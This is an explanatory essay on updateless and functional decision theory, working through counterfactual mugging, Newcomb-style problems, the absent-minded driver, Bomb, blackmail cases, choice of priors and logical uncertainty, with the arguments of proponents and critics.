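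Even when every proof is sound, the agent can do badly against a cruder opponent. In a game that Soares and Fallenstein take from Vladimir Slepnev, a human and the agent each write a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player receives the number of dollars they wrote. Otherwise, neither gets anything. The human has heard that the agent is an excellent predictor and writes 9, and the agent predicts this and writes 1.

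Supposing that the same code had a different output leads to a contradiction, so some researchers prefer to suppose that the agent had different source code. But changing the code may change other things about the world. Suppose an agent has learned over a hundred trials that the left-hand path gives more reward. A world in which its code still sends it right on the next trial might be unusual in other ways. High rewards in that world would be a poor reason for the agent to go right in the actual one.

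### Functional decision theory

Yudkowsky and Soares later developed functional decision theory, which also treats a decision as the output of an algorithm. In its simplest form, the agent chooses the best action for its decision function to output on the input it has received. This form has the same problem as Dai's first version in the game with the numbers 1 and 2. In a footnote, Yudkowsky and Soares say they prefer a form in which the agent chooses among maps from observations to actions. They add that the difference matters in certain dilemmas with several agents, but not for the problems in their paper. The preferred form is very close to UDT 1.1, and both still need an account of what follows from a false statement about an algorithm's output.

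*On Functional Decision Theory* (2018), a critical essay, traces the theory to the view that what makes behaviour rational is how well it serves the agent. In the essay's example, Newcomb's problem with both boxes transparent, almost everyone who takes one box leaves with a million dollars, and most who take both leave with $1,000. Yudkowsky and Soares count this in favour of one-boxing, but the essay argues that taking both boxes is rational because it guarantees $1,000 more than taking one.

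### Conditioning on an action or on a policy

An agent can also consider its whole future policy without being updateless. Everitt and colleagues extended evidential and causal decision theory to agents that act many times, and found two ways to do it for evidential theory and one for causal theory. Let h be the history so far, a the next action, and π the policy from now until the end of the agent's lifetime. The agents differ in the probability they give to the next observation o:

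- action-evidential: P(o | h, a)
- policy-evidential: P(o | h, π)
- causal: P(o | h, do(a))

To condition on π, the agent keeps only the histories in which every action from now on follows π. The notation do(a) means the agent treats the action a as an intervention, which cuts the link between a and any hidden state that might have produced it. Everitt and colleagues prove that intervening on the whole future policy gives the same probability for the next observation as intervening on the next action alone. Because intervening cuts these links, later actions carry no evidence about the present, so a second causal version would be redundant.

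In the parasite example, the two evidential agents disagree about visiting the doctor because they assign different probabilities to infection. Suppose an untreated parasite lowers the agent's utility by 10 and a visit to the doctor lowers it by 4, so the visit is worthwhile if the probability of infection is above 0.4. Both agents start at 0.5. The action-evidential agent still assigns 0.5 when it decides, so it goes to the doctor. The policy-evidential agent also conditions on its plan to leave any kitten alone. Suppose there is an 80% chance of meeting a kitten, and 80% of infected agents and 20% of healthy ones would pet it. The plan is then consistent with what happens in 36% of cases with the parasite (20% with no kitten, plus 16% with a kitten and no petting) and 84% of cases without it. Conditioning on the plan lowers the probability of infection to 0.36/(0.36 + 0.84) = 0.3, so the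 agent stays at home.

Both evidential agents still condition on h, so both refuse to pay Omega after tails. They also cannot plan at the start to pay, because Everitt and colleagues require a policy to be optimal after every history, and paying scores −100 after tails. Everitt and colleagues argue that an agent that later changes its mind planned badly because it wrongly predicted its own actions. A policy-evidential agent might hope to make rain less likely by resolving to do something wildly out of character if it rained. The requirement rules out this plan too, because the act would usually be a bad choice once it was raining. The updateless agent is dynamically consistent because it instead judges every later action by the ex ante score of the policy that contains it.

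A causal agent can sometimes pay to get the same result. Everitt and colleagues describe a causal agent that is offered a contract before Newcomb's predictor has acted. The contract costs $300,000 and fines the agent $2,000 if it takes both boxes. The agent signs because the fine makes one-boxing the better action whatever the boxes contain, and the predictor will foresee this. It leaves with $700,000 instead of $1,000, while an updateless agent would get the full million without a contract. After the prediction, the contract is useless to the causal agent, so it declines.

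### Recovering the best policy by changing beliefs about location

An agent that updates and reasons causally can still reach the ex ante optimum in many problems if it is suitably unsure of where it is.

Cooper and colleagues illustrate this with the predictor that is right 75% of the time. Suppose it flips a coin. If the coin lands heads, it fills the opaque box at random. If the coin lands tails, it simulates the agent and fills the box if the simulated agent takes only one. An agent looking at the boxes could be the real agent after heads, the real agent after tails, or the simulation. A rule called generalised thirding, or the self-indication assumption (SIA), gives each possibility a credence in proportion to how often it occurs on average. Each of the three occurs half the time, so each gets 1/3. One-boxing gains $1,000,000 if the agent is the simulation and loses $1,000 otherwise,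 so it is better than two-boxing by about $332,667 on average.

The ex ante scores differ by $499,000, exactly one and a half times as much, and the agent faces the choice an average of one and a half times. The two numbers match because, under generalised thirding, the causal advantage of an action is proportional to the slope of the ex ante score, the rate at which the score changes as the policy shifts slightly towards that action. No small shift improves a policy that has the best ex ante score, so a causal agent that expects to follow the policy has no reason to deviate. Decision theorists call such a policy ratifiable.

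Piccione and Rubinstein proved in 1997 that every ex ante optimal policy is ratifiable in this sense, for problems in which every decision belongs to the agent or an exact copy of it. In 2016 Jessica Taylor gave a version for memoryless environments, where the agent acts only on its current observation. An agent using causal decision theory (CDT) with SIA could follow any optimal updateless policy, but it could also follow other policies, so the shorthand sometimes used for her result, "UDT = CDT + SIA", is too strong.

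The absent-minded driver shows why. Let the first exit now be worth 1, the second 0, and driving past both 2. If the driver continues with probability x at each exit, the ex ante score is

(1 − x) · 1 + x(1 − x) · 0 + x² · 2 = 1 − x + 2x²

The best policy is always to continue, which scores 2. A driver who expects to leave at every exit, however, is certain to be at the first one, since nobody with that policy reaches the second. Continuing would lead only to the second exit, where the driver expects to leave with 0, so it is better to leave now and take 1. Always leaving is therefore ratifiable, although it scores half as much as the best policy. Continuing with probability 1/4 is also ratifiable, because the slope of the score is zero there and the causal agent is indifferent, but it scores 0.875, the lowest score available.

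An evidential agent can avoid this trap with halfing, a rule that keeps each history's probability unchanged and divides it equally among the copies within that history. When the driver adds up the utilities with these weights, the weights in each history sum to that history's probability, so the total is the ex ante score. But the rule does not determine what the agent would do on a different observation. In the game with payments of $10 and $4, an agent that sees 1 still needs a belief about its output on 2. To be sure of finding the better map from observations to outputs, one has to compare whole maps.

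Cooper and colleagues extend the causal result to predictors and relatives who are not exact copies. They use a dependence function, which gives the probability that the other party takes each action under each policy the agent might have. If the function is a polynomial that can be written with no negative coefficients, the agent can model the other party as running a fixed number of simulations and responding to the simulated actions. If it is only continuous, a series of such models approximates the real problem increasingly well, and policies that are ratifiable in the models approach the ex ante optimum. If it is differentiable, the agent can use simulations that match the dependence near its current policy, or a more general rule for its credences that doesn't need simulations. With either method, the ratifiable policies include every ex ante optimal one.

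Their example with imperfect copies is a prisoner's dilemma between the twins Dorothea and Theodora. Theodora decides twice, with her memory wiped in between, and counts as cooperating only if she cooperates both times. Dorothea can model Theodora as running three simulations of Dorothea for each decision and, with probability 5/6, doing what the majority of them do. That makes six simulations for every real Dorothea, so she gives herself a 1/7 chance of being real. Three policies are ratifiable: never cooperating, cooperating with probability of about 0.36, and cooperating with probability of about 0.88. The last has the best ex ante score, about 2.19, followed by never cooperating at about 2.08 and the middle policy at about 1.68.

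The method can fail when the dependence function jumps. Cooper and colleagues show that in some such problems, no reasonable rule for self-location makes the optimal policy ratifiable. An Omega that rewards only agents who are certain to pay creates such a jump. The results also assume that the other parties' actions at different times are independent once their policies are fixed, and the main results cover agents that use the same policy at every decision point, not agents that can respond differently to different observations.

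In counterfactual mugging, the method gives a different reason for paying. Suppose that when the coin lands heads, Omega makes its prediction by simulating the agent being told that it landed tails. An agent that hears this is equally likely to be the real agent on tails or the simulation on heads. If it cares about what the real agent receives, paying is worth 0.5 × 10,000 − 0.5 × 100 = 4,950, the same as the ex ante difference. This agent pays because it may be on the heads branch. An agent that is certain the coin landed tails cannot use this argument, but an updateless agent would pay even with that certainty.

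## Arguments for and against counting branches known not to be actual

The usual argument for paying with that certainty starts from an agent that could have tied its own hands before the toss:

1. If a rational agent could bind itself in advance, it would bind itself to the policy with the best ex ante score.
2. An agent should not need a means of binding itself in order to act rationally.
3. Therefore, a rational agent follows the policy with the best ex ante score even when nothing binds it.

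In counterfactual mugging that policy is to pay Omega after tails.

### Binding oneself in advance

Few people dispute premise 1 when the agent really has the opportunity to bind itself. Signing an enforceable contract before the toss raises its expected gain from 0 to $4,950. How much this proves depends on what binding means, and *Binding and Its Consequences* (Meacham 2010) distinguishes two meanings. An agent might have extra options, meaning that at any point it can pick a whole plan and go straight to the outcome the plan would have led to. Or it might have extra willpower, meaning that it always carries out what it planned. Willpower alone doesn't help an agent that maximises expected utility at every step, because it can only plan acts it would have chosen anyway. Premise 1 is therefore about agents with extra options.

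Those options can come too late. A causal agent gains nothing by signing a contract after Newcomb's predictor has acted, and an agent facing Omega first hears of the game after the coin has landed. Premise 1 then describes a commitment the agent would have made if it had had the chance, and a defender of premise 2 has to explain why that hypothetical commitment should govern what the agent does now.

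### Doing without a means of binding

In *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding*, Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2003) reject premise 2. In one of their examples, Satan's Apple, Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces and offers them to Eve one at a time, faster and faster, so that all the offers fit into a short period. If she takes infinitely many pieces, she has to leave the Garden of Eden. In Meacham's version, the pieces are worth 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, and expulsion is worth −10. Taking one more piece never turns a finite number of pieces into an infinite one, so each piece is worth taking whatever Eve does about the rest. If she reasons this way every time, she takes them all and scores 1 − 10 = −9. A binding promise to stop after a hundred pieces would have given her almost 1.

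Arntzenius and colleagues conclude that if Eve can't bind herself, and is sure that her choices don't influence one another, she is rationally required to take every piece. They compare her to a group of advisers, one for each piece, who decide simultaneously in separate cubicles. Adviser 37 controls only piece 37 and should recommend taking it. No adviser makes a mistake, yet together they get Eve expelled. On this view, Eve reasons correctly but lacks the useful ability to bind herself. Rationality, on the same view, applies to single decisions because an agent only ever faces single decisions.

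Meacham thinks this excuses too much, and compares it with a defence of causal decision theory in the Death in Damascus case. A man must spend tomorrow in Damascus or Aleppo, and Death will be waiting in the city where it predicted he would go. Whenever he leans towards one city, causal reasoning favours the other. The defence is that a coin Death couldn't predict would end his wavering and give him a 50% chance of survival. But having the coin changes the problem, and a theory that works well with it may still work badly without it. Similarly, what Eve could do with a binding promise is irrelevant to whether she chooses well without one.

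Meacham does accept that a theory is blameless if no rule could save an unbound agent. He then describes a rule that can save Eve, which he calls cohesive decision theory. Let S be a comprehensive strategy, which assigns an act to every decision problem the agent might face. Its score is

CoEU(S) = Σ ic(w : S) · iu(w)

The sum runs over possible worlds w, where iu(w) is the agent's initial utility for w and ic(w : S) is its initial credence in w on the supposition that it follows S. The agent performs the act that the best strategy assigns to its present problem, or uses a nearly best strategy if there is no best one, as with the apple. It needs no earlier plan or unusual willpower to do this. What the agent has learned still matters, because its current credences are part of the problem it faces, and a strategy can assign different acts to different credences. In the evidential version,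 supposing S means conditioning on it, so the agent pays Omega. The rule resembles updateless decision theory but doesn't treat the agent as an algorithm.

Arntzenius later devised a case without infinities, which Meacham also discusses. The Yankees have a 90% chance of winning each of ten games against the Red Sox. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before each bet, an infallible predictor tells the agent whether it will win the bet. An evidential agent prefers the Red Sox whichever news it hears, since winning $2 beats winning $1 and losing $1 beats losing $2. It therefore bets on the Red Sox all ten times and can expect to lose $7. An agent that follows cohesive decision theory scores its strategies without the predictor's news, bets on the Yankees every time and can expect to gain $7.

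These cases support premise 2 because the agent that evaluates each choice separately ends up worse off in the actual world. An agent that refuses Omega after tails, by contrast, keeps its $100 and gives up only what it would have gained on the heads branch. One can therefore agree with Meacham about Eve and still refuse to pay Omega.

Meacham admits that cohesive decision theory has strange results of its own. Suppose an alcoholic enjoys her local bar but expects to start drinking if she goes. Going and staying sober is the best strategy, so under the theory she should go. Starting on the best policy is risky for an agent that may not stick to it.

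### What the agent knows after tails

In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (MacAskill, 2019), the philosopher William MacAskill proposes a principle called Guaranteed Payoffs, under which an agent that is certain what each action will bring must take the action with the highest utility. An agent that pays Omega $100 after tails violates this principle, because it knows that the payment will gain it nothing in the actual world.

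MacAskill illustrates the principle with a case called Bomb. An agent is alone in the universe and must take one of two open boxes. The left box contains a bomb that will burn the agent to death, and the right box costs $100 to take. In a note, a long-dead predictor explains that it put the bomb in the left box because it expected the agent to take the right one. The predictor errs once in a trillion trillion cases. MacAskill argues that an agent following functional decision theory takes the left box and burns, because if its algorithm output "left", the predictor would almost certainly have put no bomb there.

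The original case does not specify what the predictor's simulation sees. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* (2026) removes this ambiguity by having the predictor forecast what the agent would do on seeing the bomb. Let D be the amount of money whose loss the agent considers as bad as burning to death. Then

ex ante score of left = −10⁻²⁴ · D

ex ante score of right ≈ −100

Left has the better score if D is below 10²⁶ dollars. An agent that wouldn't trade its life for any sum goes right on either score. For any other agent, the policy of going left saves $100 and carries a risk of death far smaller than that of crossing a road. But an agent reading the note knows it is in the rare case where going left is fatal.

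Demski replies, in a comment on MacAskill's essay, that going left is optimal under the probabilities that define the problem. He argues that a decision problem should come with an account of how agents get into it, which he calls its construction, and that we should grade agents on how they do across the whole construction. Almost every agent with a policy of going left finds an empty box. MacAskill had objected to scoring by the prior with the example of someone who used to expect to prefer avocado sandwiches to hummus ones, but has since tasted both and prefers hummus. That person should obviously choose hummus. Demski answers that an updateless agent would also choose hummus, because its policy is a function of what it learns, and "take whichever I turn out to like" scores better ex ante than "take avocado".

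Demski's answer resolves the sandwich case but not the bomb case. A critic can agree that taking left is the better policy across the whole scenario and still ask why someone facing a live bomb should care. It would be circular to reply that agents who take left do better on average, because the average includes the branches whose relevance is in dispute. Defenders sometimes say that decision theory is advice we work out ahead of time, when both branches are still possible. This is a good reason to adopt a policy ahead of time, but an agent that starts thinking about the matter only after the coin has landed tails needs some other reason to adopt it.

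One can also reply that the agent might not be real. In the discussion below *On Functional Decision Theory*, a reader relays the argument that a person facing blackmail might be only the hypothetical version of themselves that the blackmailer is imagining, and that refusing makes this likely. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, who wrote the essay, responds that he is sure he is real and that nothing he does could make him hypothetical. He may be wrong to be sure if the blackmailer runs a conscious simulation, but an agent that knows it is real still has to decide whether the other branch matters.

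### Good dispositions and right acts

Schwarz gives a version of the blackmail problem in which someone can avoid ruin by paying a blackmailer $1 once. The blackmailer is extremely good, though not infallible, at predicting who will pay, and the victim is certain never to face anything like this again. A functional agent refuses, because agents who refuse seldom attract blackmail. Schwarz finds this absurd, since once the blackmail has happened, "not being blackmailed isn't on the table". He concedes that neither side can prove its verdict from neutral premises.

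Schwarz then questions the claim that functional agents do better. Among people already facing the blackmailer, those who pay do far better than those who refuse. People who would refuse may still do better over their whole lifetimes, because they face fewer threats. Schwarz thinks it is sensible for an engineer designing an agent to compare lifetimes, but he denies that this comparison settles what the agent should do once the threat arrives.

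MacAskill borrows a similar distinction from moral philosophy between a criterion of rightness, which determines which acts are right, and a decision procedure, which is a method for choosing acts. A utilitarian may hold that the right act is the one that produces the most wellbeing, yet do more good by following simple rules about honesty and kindness. MacAskill's proposal, which he calls Global CDT, applies causal decision theory to everything we evaluate, including acts, characters and rules. It can then be right to be the sort of person who cooperates or resists blackmail, and wrong to perform the act that this character leads to. In Omega's case, it can be good to be an agent that pays even if it is not rational to pay.

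Whether it is good to be such an agent also depends on the other agents around it. In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) compare theories by the utility that agents achieve in "fair" problems, where the outcome depends only on how the agent behaves. Schwarz and MacAskill both complain that nobody has given a neutral definition of fairness. Some restriction is certainly necessary, because for any theory, one can invent a world that punishes its followers. A LessWrong reply made this point in response to *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*, a June 2026 essay that again criticized the theory.

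*UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* (Dai, 2023) presents a more troubling case. A population of updateless agents contains a few causal ones, and nobody can tell them apart. Agents are paired at random for a single prisoner's dilemma. Suppose mutual cooperation gives each agent 2, mutual defection gives each 1, and a lone defector gets 3 while its partner gets 0. If 98% of the population is updateless, those agents cooperate because they will probably meet another updateless agent. They average 0.98 × 2 = 1.96. The causal agents defect and average 0.98 × 3 + 0.02 × 1 = 2.96. Nobody singles out updateless agents for punishment, yet a designer adding one more agent would do better to add a causal one.

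Schwarz suggests that designers could get much of the benefit by changing what agents care about. A causal agent that would rather ruin a blackmailer than submit will refuse to pay, and one that cares about its twin as much as about itself will cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma. Blackmail and cooperation both come up in ordinary life. Schwarz admits that this approach would not make a causal agent one-box in Newcomb's problem, but he thinks that problem practically never arises.

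Under global CDT, the value of a disposition to pay depends on when the agent acquires it. Before the toss, having the disposition is worth $4,950 if Omega hasn't yet made its prediction. After tails, acquiring it is worth −$100, just like the act of paying. Global CDT therefore gives an agent that first considers the matter after tails no reason to pay, or even to become disposed to pay. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* raises this problem for situations that an agent failed to anticipate. It proposes that agents commit now, once and for all, to doing whatever it would have been good to have committed to earlier. An agent that has done this pays Omega out of loyalty to its past self, and need not call the payment rational.

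This proposal accepts the critics' use of the word "rational" and keeps nearly all of the behaviour of updateless agents. Critics and defenders could then agree on how to build an agent that is likely to meet Omega, but they would still disagree about what an agent should do if it never made the commitment and faces Omega after the coin has landed tails.

### Objections to linking decisions through algorithms

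Some criticisms of functional decision theory concern the link between separate runs of an algorithm, not the ex ante score. Levinstein and Soares (2020), in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, call this link subjunctive dependence. MacAskill doubts that there is any fact about which physical processes implement the same algorithm. He imagines a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign wherever ours shows none, and none wherever ours shows one. Whether the two calculators run the same algorithm depends on what a minus sign means in that country, not on anything inside the machines. They run the same algorithm if it means "positive" and different ones if it means "negative".

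MacAskill also notes that a predictor may be accurate without running anything like the agent's algorithm. For example, if Scottish people tend to take one box and English people two, the predictor could just check nationality. A functional agent should then treat the correlation as merely statistical and take both boxes, even though one-boxers still end up richer. Schwarz asks what the agent should hold fixed when it considers what would follow if its theory gave a different answer in one problem. If its answers in other problems could change too, it might choose an act here because of the benefits of a different act elsewhere.

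In his comment on MacAskill's essay, Demski says that updateless decision theory doesn't need a way to compare algorithms when a single agent faces a known tree of histories. The tree already gives every policy an ex ante score. Counterfactual mugging and Bomb can both take this form, so solving the problem of comparing algorithms would not answer the objection that paying gains the agent nothing.

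### Plans, past risks and present selves

Philosophers and economists debated whether earlier plans should govern later choices long before the Omega thought experiments. Edward McClennen defended resolute choice, in which an agent carries out the plan it adopted even when dropping it would look better given the remaining options. In 1994, David Gauthier defended the more limited view that an agent should carry out a plan only if it can expect to do better by continuing than it would have done had it never adopted the plan.

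Updateless agents pay both in Parfit's hitchhiker and when Omega's coin lands tails, but Gauthier's test supports paying only in the first case. In Parfit's hitchhiker, a driver who predicts people accurately rescues a stranded traveller only because he foresees that the traveller will pay him $1,000 on reaching the city. Even after paying, the traveller is better off than he would have been without that plan, since he would have died in the desert. An agent that planned to pay Omega and sees tails ends up $100 worse off than it would have been without the plan.

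Meacham points out that resolute choice also requires a plan, and Omega's victim never made one. Ferrero (2010), in *Decisions, Diachronic Autonomy & the Division of Deliberative Labor*, argues that a decision binds our later conduct through rational authority, and that someone who acts on an earlier decision remains in rational control. If so, people can bind themselves to some extent without contracts or machinery, but only through decisions they have actually made. Bermúdez (2010) objects that resolute choice looks compelling from the perspective of someone assessing the agent's conduct, but the agent has to act from a different perspective.

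Economists have disagreed about whether branches that have dropped out of a decision tree can matter. Peter Hammond argued in the 1980s that a rational agent treats what is left of a tree as though it were the whole tree. From this and related assumptions he derived the independence axiom, on which expected utility theory rests. Mark Machina rejected the argument in 1989 for agents whose preferences don't fit that theory. A mother with one treat and two children may prefer tossing a coin to giving the treat to either child outright. If the loser asks for another toss, she can refuse, because that child has already had a fair chance. The risk the child took in the first toss still affects the value of what happens now.

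Machina's mother gives weight to an unreached branch because of what she values. Counterfactual mugging produces the same pattern for an agent with ordinary preferences, because the environment depends on the agent's policy. Machina's argument shows that ignoring the lost branch is an assumption that needs defending, but not that a person who cares only about money should pay for a prize that is gone. Updateless agents maximise expected utility but give up the separate treatment of branches from which Hammond derived the expected utility formula, so they need another justification for using it.

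Brian Hedden takes the opposite view from McClennen. He argues that what an agent ought to do at a given time depends only on its state of mind at that time, and that its past and future selves have no more authority over it than other people do. On this view, a series of choices can go badly as a whole even if no single choice is irrational. This generalizes what Arntzenius and colleagues concluded about Eve.

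*Dynamic Causal Decision Theory* (Schwarz 2021) tests the same idea on Arif Ahmed's Newcomb Insurance puzzle. The opaque box holds $100 if the predictor expected one-boxing, and the other box is empty. After choosing, the agent bets on whether the prediction was right. Betting "right" wins $25 or loses $75, and betting "wrong" wins $75 or loses $25.

| Plan | Predictor expected one-boxing | Predictor expected two-boxing |
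|---|---|---|
| One-box, bet "right" | 125 | −75 |
| One-box, bet "wrong" | 75 | 75 |
| Two-box, bet "right" | 25 | 25 |
| Two-box, bet "wrong" | 175 | −25 |

The predictor is nearly always right, so the agent should bet "right" after choosing its boxes. On the version of causal decision theory that Schwarz prefers, it should also one-box. Yet two-boxing and betting "wrong" would earn $50 more whatever the prediction was. Schwarz replies that the agent never controls both choices at once, so judging it by its whole plan is like blaming one prisoner in a prisoner's dilemma because both would have done better by cooperating.

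The conflict in this puzzle comes from comparing plans while holding the prediction fixed. An ex ante score that conditions on the policy is about 125 for one-boxing and betting "right", and about −25 for the plan that supposedly improves on it, so the agent Schwarz describes follows the best policy anyway. His point about control is a stronger objection to paying Omega, because there the ex ante score and the agent's causal reasoning conflict after the coin lands tails.

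### The counterfactual prisoner's dilemma

A variant of Omega's game removes the feature that made paying look pointless. Omega tosses a fair coin and asks the agent for $100 whichever way the coin lands. Omega also gives the agent $10,000 if it predicts that the agent would have paid had the coin landed the other way. With perfect predictions, the results in dollars are as follows:

| Policy | If heads | If tails | Ex ante score |
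|---|---|---|---|
| Always pay | 9,900 | 9,900 | 9,900 |
| Pay only on heads | −100 | 10,000 | 4,950 |
| Pay only on tails | 10,000 | −100 | 4,950 |
| Never pay | 0 | 0 | 0 |

After the toss, paying still does not cause the agent to receive the reward. If the agent has seen tails, its reward depends on its instruction for heads, so keeping the $100 leaves it $100 richer whatever that instruction is. The same reasoning applies after heads. An agent that reasons this way after either result never pays and gets nothing, while one that always pays ends up with $9,900 however the coin lands. The name comes from the resemblance to a prisoner's dilemma in which the two players are the agent's responses to heads and to tails.

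Here the payer is richer in the actual world however the coin lands, so the comparison no longer relies on an average over branches. A critic can't object, as in counterfactual mugging, that the payer's advantage exists only in a world that never came about. Someone who cares only about the actual branch and chooses a policy before the toss should therefore choose to pay whichever way the coin lands. The payer also passes Gauthier's test, since it does better on either branch than it would have without the plan.

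The same conclusion does not follow for the original case, because there the payer is poorer after tails. Suppose we reduce the reward on tails to $50 and leave the reward on heads at $10,000. Always paying now yields $9,900 after heads and −$50 after tails. It still has by far the better ex ante score, but it now does worse than refusing after tails, so to prefer it we have to accept a loss on one branch for a gain on the other. Counterfactual mugging requires the same trade, and critics of paying reject it once they know which branch is real.

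An agent can also pay in the new game without being updateless. Suppose an evidential agent has seen tails and updated on it. Paying now is evidence about what it would have done after heads, since it would have faced much the same request and reasoned in the same way. It should pay if paying raises the probability that it would have paid on heads by more than one percentage point, because 1% of $10,000 is $100. In counterfactual mugging, such evidence gives the agent no reason to pay after tails. The new game is therefore a problem for agents that treat their two responses as independent, but it doesn't settle whether an agent should discard what it has observed.

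A causal agent can also give the reply it gives in Newcomb's problem. It can agree that agents who pay are richer, but say that their wealth comes from how they would have responded had the coin landed the other way, which they can no longer affect. Anyone who finds this reply unconvincing in Newcomb's problem will find it unconvincing here too.

### Which prior, and whose values

An agent may accept that it should follow the policy with the best ex ante score, but it still has to know which prior to use. Meacham considers three candidates for the initial credences in his formula. The first is the credences the agent happened to start with, but this choice is arbitrary because nothing makes them better than later ones. The second, which he prefers, is what he calls ur-priors, the credences the agent ought to have if it had no evidence. The third is the initial credences of an ideal subject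 in the agent's situation.

The choice of prior can decide whether the agent pays, because even a perfectly predicted agent should pay only if heads had a prior probability above 1 in 101. Two people might now agree about everything, including that the coin was fair and landed tails, even though one of them started with a prior of 1 in 1,000 for heads. If each scores policies by their first credences, that person refuses to pay because of an opinion they no longer hold, while the other pays. Objective Bayesians, who think that evidence-free credences have a single correct value, can avoid this result with ur-priors. Subjective Bayesians allow ur-priors to differ between people, so they still face this problem, in addition to what an agent loses by committing itself before it has learned anything.

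Meacham considers the objection that an agent should do what seems reasonable by its current credences. He replies that this begs the question, because the dispute is about whether acting reasonably means maximising expected utility by current credences. He would justify cohesive decision theory by how well its prescriptions match our intuitions about cases. The case for the theory is therefore vulnerable to examples like Bomb, where most people's intuitions conflict with what it prescribes.

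In Schwarz's case Procreation, a man is deciding whether to have children, which he knows would make his life miserable. He believes that his father faced the same choice and followed the same decision theory. Suppose he values a miserable life at 10, a contented one at 30 and never existing at 0. If he takes his existence for granted, staying childless is worth 30 and having children is worth 10. From a prior that leaves his existence open, a policy of having children scores close to 10, while a policy of staying childless scores 30 times the probability that he would have been born anyway. If that probability is below a third, the policy that makes him miserable scores higher. Schwarz presents the case as an objection to functional decision theory, but it is equally awkward for anyone who scores policies from a prior that predates the agent.

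Dai has come to doubt his own theory's treatment of selfish preferences. These are indexical values, which an agent can express only with words like "I", "here" or "now", as in "I want to be comfortable". Dai observes that indexical values are not reflectively consistent, meaning that an agent who has them would want to change them. Suppose a selfish agent is about to be copied, and each copy will be able to give up $1 so that the other receives $10. Beforehand, the agent wants both copies to do this, because it expects to be one of them. Afterwards, each copy knows which one it is and prefers to keep its dollar. The original agent would therefore prefer its successors to care about both copies.

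Updateless decision theory avoids the inconsistency because nothing in its utility function marks one place in the world's programs as "me". Such an agent can care about the person who saw tails, but it cannot come to care more about that person after learning that it is that person. Humans do seem to have this extra concern for themselves, and Dai leaves open what they should do about it. Someone who refuses Omega may be acting on selfish values that the theory cannot express, without having made any error about probabilities.

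Dai has a related doubt about anthropic reasoning, which concerns what an agent should believe about its own location when there are several copies of it. Suppose a fair coin produces one copy of an agent on heads and two on tails. Before learning the result, each copy can buy a ticket that pays $1 if the coin landed tails. If the agent wants to maximize the copies' total winnings, a ticket at price x is worth 0.5 × 2(1 − x) − 0.5x, which is positive when x is below 2/3. If it wants to maximize their average winnings, the ticket is worth 0.5(1 − x) − 0.5x, which is positive when x is below 1/2. Thirders and halfers betting only for themselves would also pay up to 2/3 and 1/2, respectively. Updateless decision theory thus turns a dispute about what to believe into a difference in what agents want. Dai asks whether that is correct and, if so, where such preferences would come from. He is no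 longer sure that the theory is on the right track, and knows of no definitive solution to either problem.

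## Branches that turn out to be logically impossible

*Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty*, a sequel to Nesov's original post, replaces the coin in the mugging with the 10,000th digit of pi. The digit is 8, so Omega asks for the $100, and the branch with an odd digit is logically impossible.

An agent that hasn't calculated the digit has no reason to favour odd or even. If it gives each a probability of 1/2, paying still has an ex ante score of 4,950. If Omega had picked the digit's position at random, that random choice would replace the coin toss. When the position is fixed, the 1/2 reflects only the fact that the agent hasn't yet calculated the digit.

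### Probabilities for unfinished calculations

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes two ways of being unsure what a computer will output. We may not know its input, which might depend on a coin toss that we didn't see and can learn about only by observation. Or we may know both the program and the input but not have worked out the result. For example, if the program computes whether the 87,653rd digit of pi is even, we can learn the answer just by thinking.

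Standard probability theory doesn't allow uncertainty about the digit. If A implies B, then B must be at least as probable as A. In logic, any statement implies every logical truth, so "1 + 1 = 2", which has probability 1, implies any true claim about a digit of pi, and that claim must also have probability 1. A reasoner that obeyed all the laws of probability would therefore be certain from the start that the 10,000th digit is even. Its ex ante scores would be −100 for paying and 0 for refusing, the same as its ex post scores. In this version of the mugging, the ex ante and ex post scores conflict only for an agent with limited computing power.

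Garrabrant and colleagues treat such an agent's probabilities as market prices. A share in a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. Each day the agent sets a price for each share, and that price is its probability for the sentence. Meanwhile, a slow theorem prover adds to a list of proven statements. The agent is a logical inductor if no trader with an efficiently computable strategy can make unlimited profits by trading at its prices while risking only a limited loss. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computer program can meet this condition.

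If nobody has a quick way to predict late digits of pi, a logical inductor learns to price "the nth digit is a 7" at about 10 cents, since a trader could profit from any lasting error. It likewise prices "the nth digit is even" at about 50 cents until it has had time to find out more. Every price eventually settles, because a trader could make endless money from a price that kept swinging by buying low and selling high (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017, *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*).

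The method is a theoretical model. It wastes computing power, its guarantees hold only in the long run, and it doesn't choose actions. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) develops a related theory for agents that make a series of decisions, which can include bets on digits of pi.

### What Omega has to work out

The agent uses a price to decide how much weight to give the odd branch. Omega also has to determine what the agent would do if the digit were different, and the original post proposes altering the agent's program to do this. Take the 10,001st digit, which is 5, and an agent whose program pays only if the digit is odd. If Omega runs the program unaltered, the program calculates a 5 and pays. To find out what the program would do with an even digit, Omega replaces the test "is the digit odd?" with the answer "no" and runs the rest. The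 altered program doesn't pay, so Omega withholds the $10,000.

In the comments, Dai asked whether an agent should also pay if Omega used the parity of 0 instead of a digit of pi. He concluded that there is no objective answer to what a program would do if a false mathematical statement were true, because the result depends on how Omega constructs the counterfactual. An agent that knew Omega's method in advance could rewrite itself to get a favourable result, so no decision algorithm would always choose to leave itself unchanged. According to a reply in the same discussion, knowledge of a distant digit enters the agent's reasoning at one identifiable place, while knowledge that 0 is even affects nearly everything, so the second counterfactual is harder to construct but not different in kind.

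The question does have a definite answer if Omega asks what the agent would do when *told* that the digit is even. Omega can run the program with that message as its input. A comment on *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* points out that this no longer works if the agent checks the digit for itself, because a correct check would show that the message is false. Dai suggested another reason to pay. If Omega tests agents by altering their code, an agent that calculates an even digit can't tell whether the digit is really even or Omega has tampered with the calculation. The agent then pays because it may be the one Omega is testing, much like the agent in the previous version that might have been a simulation.

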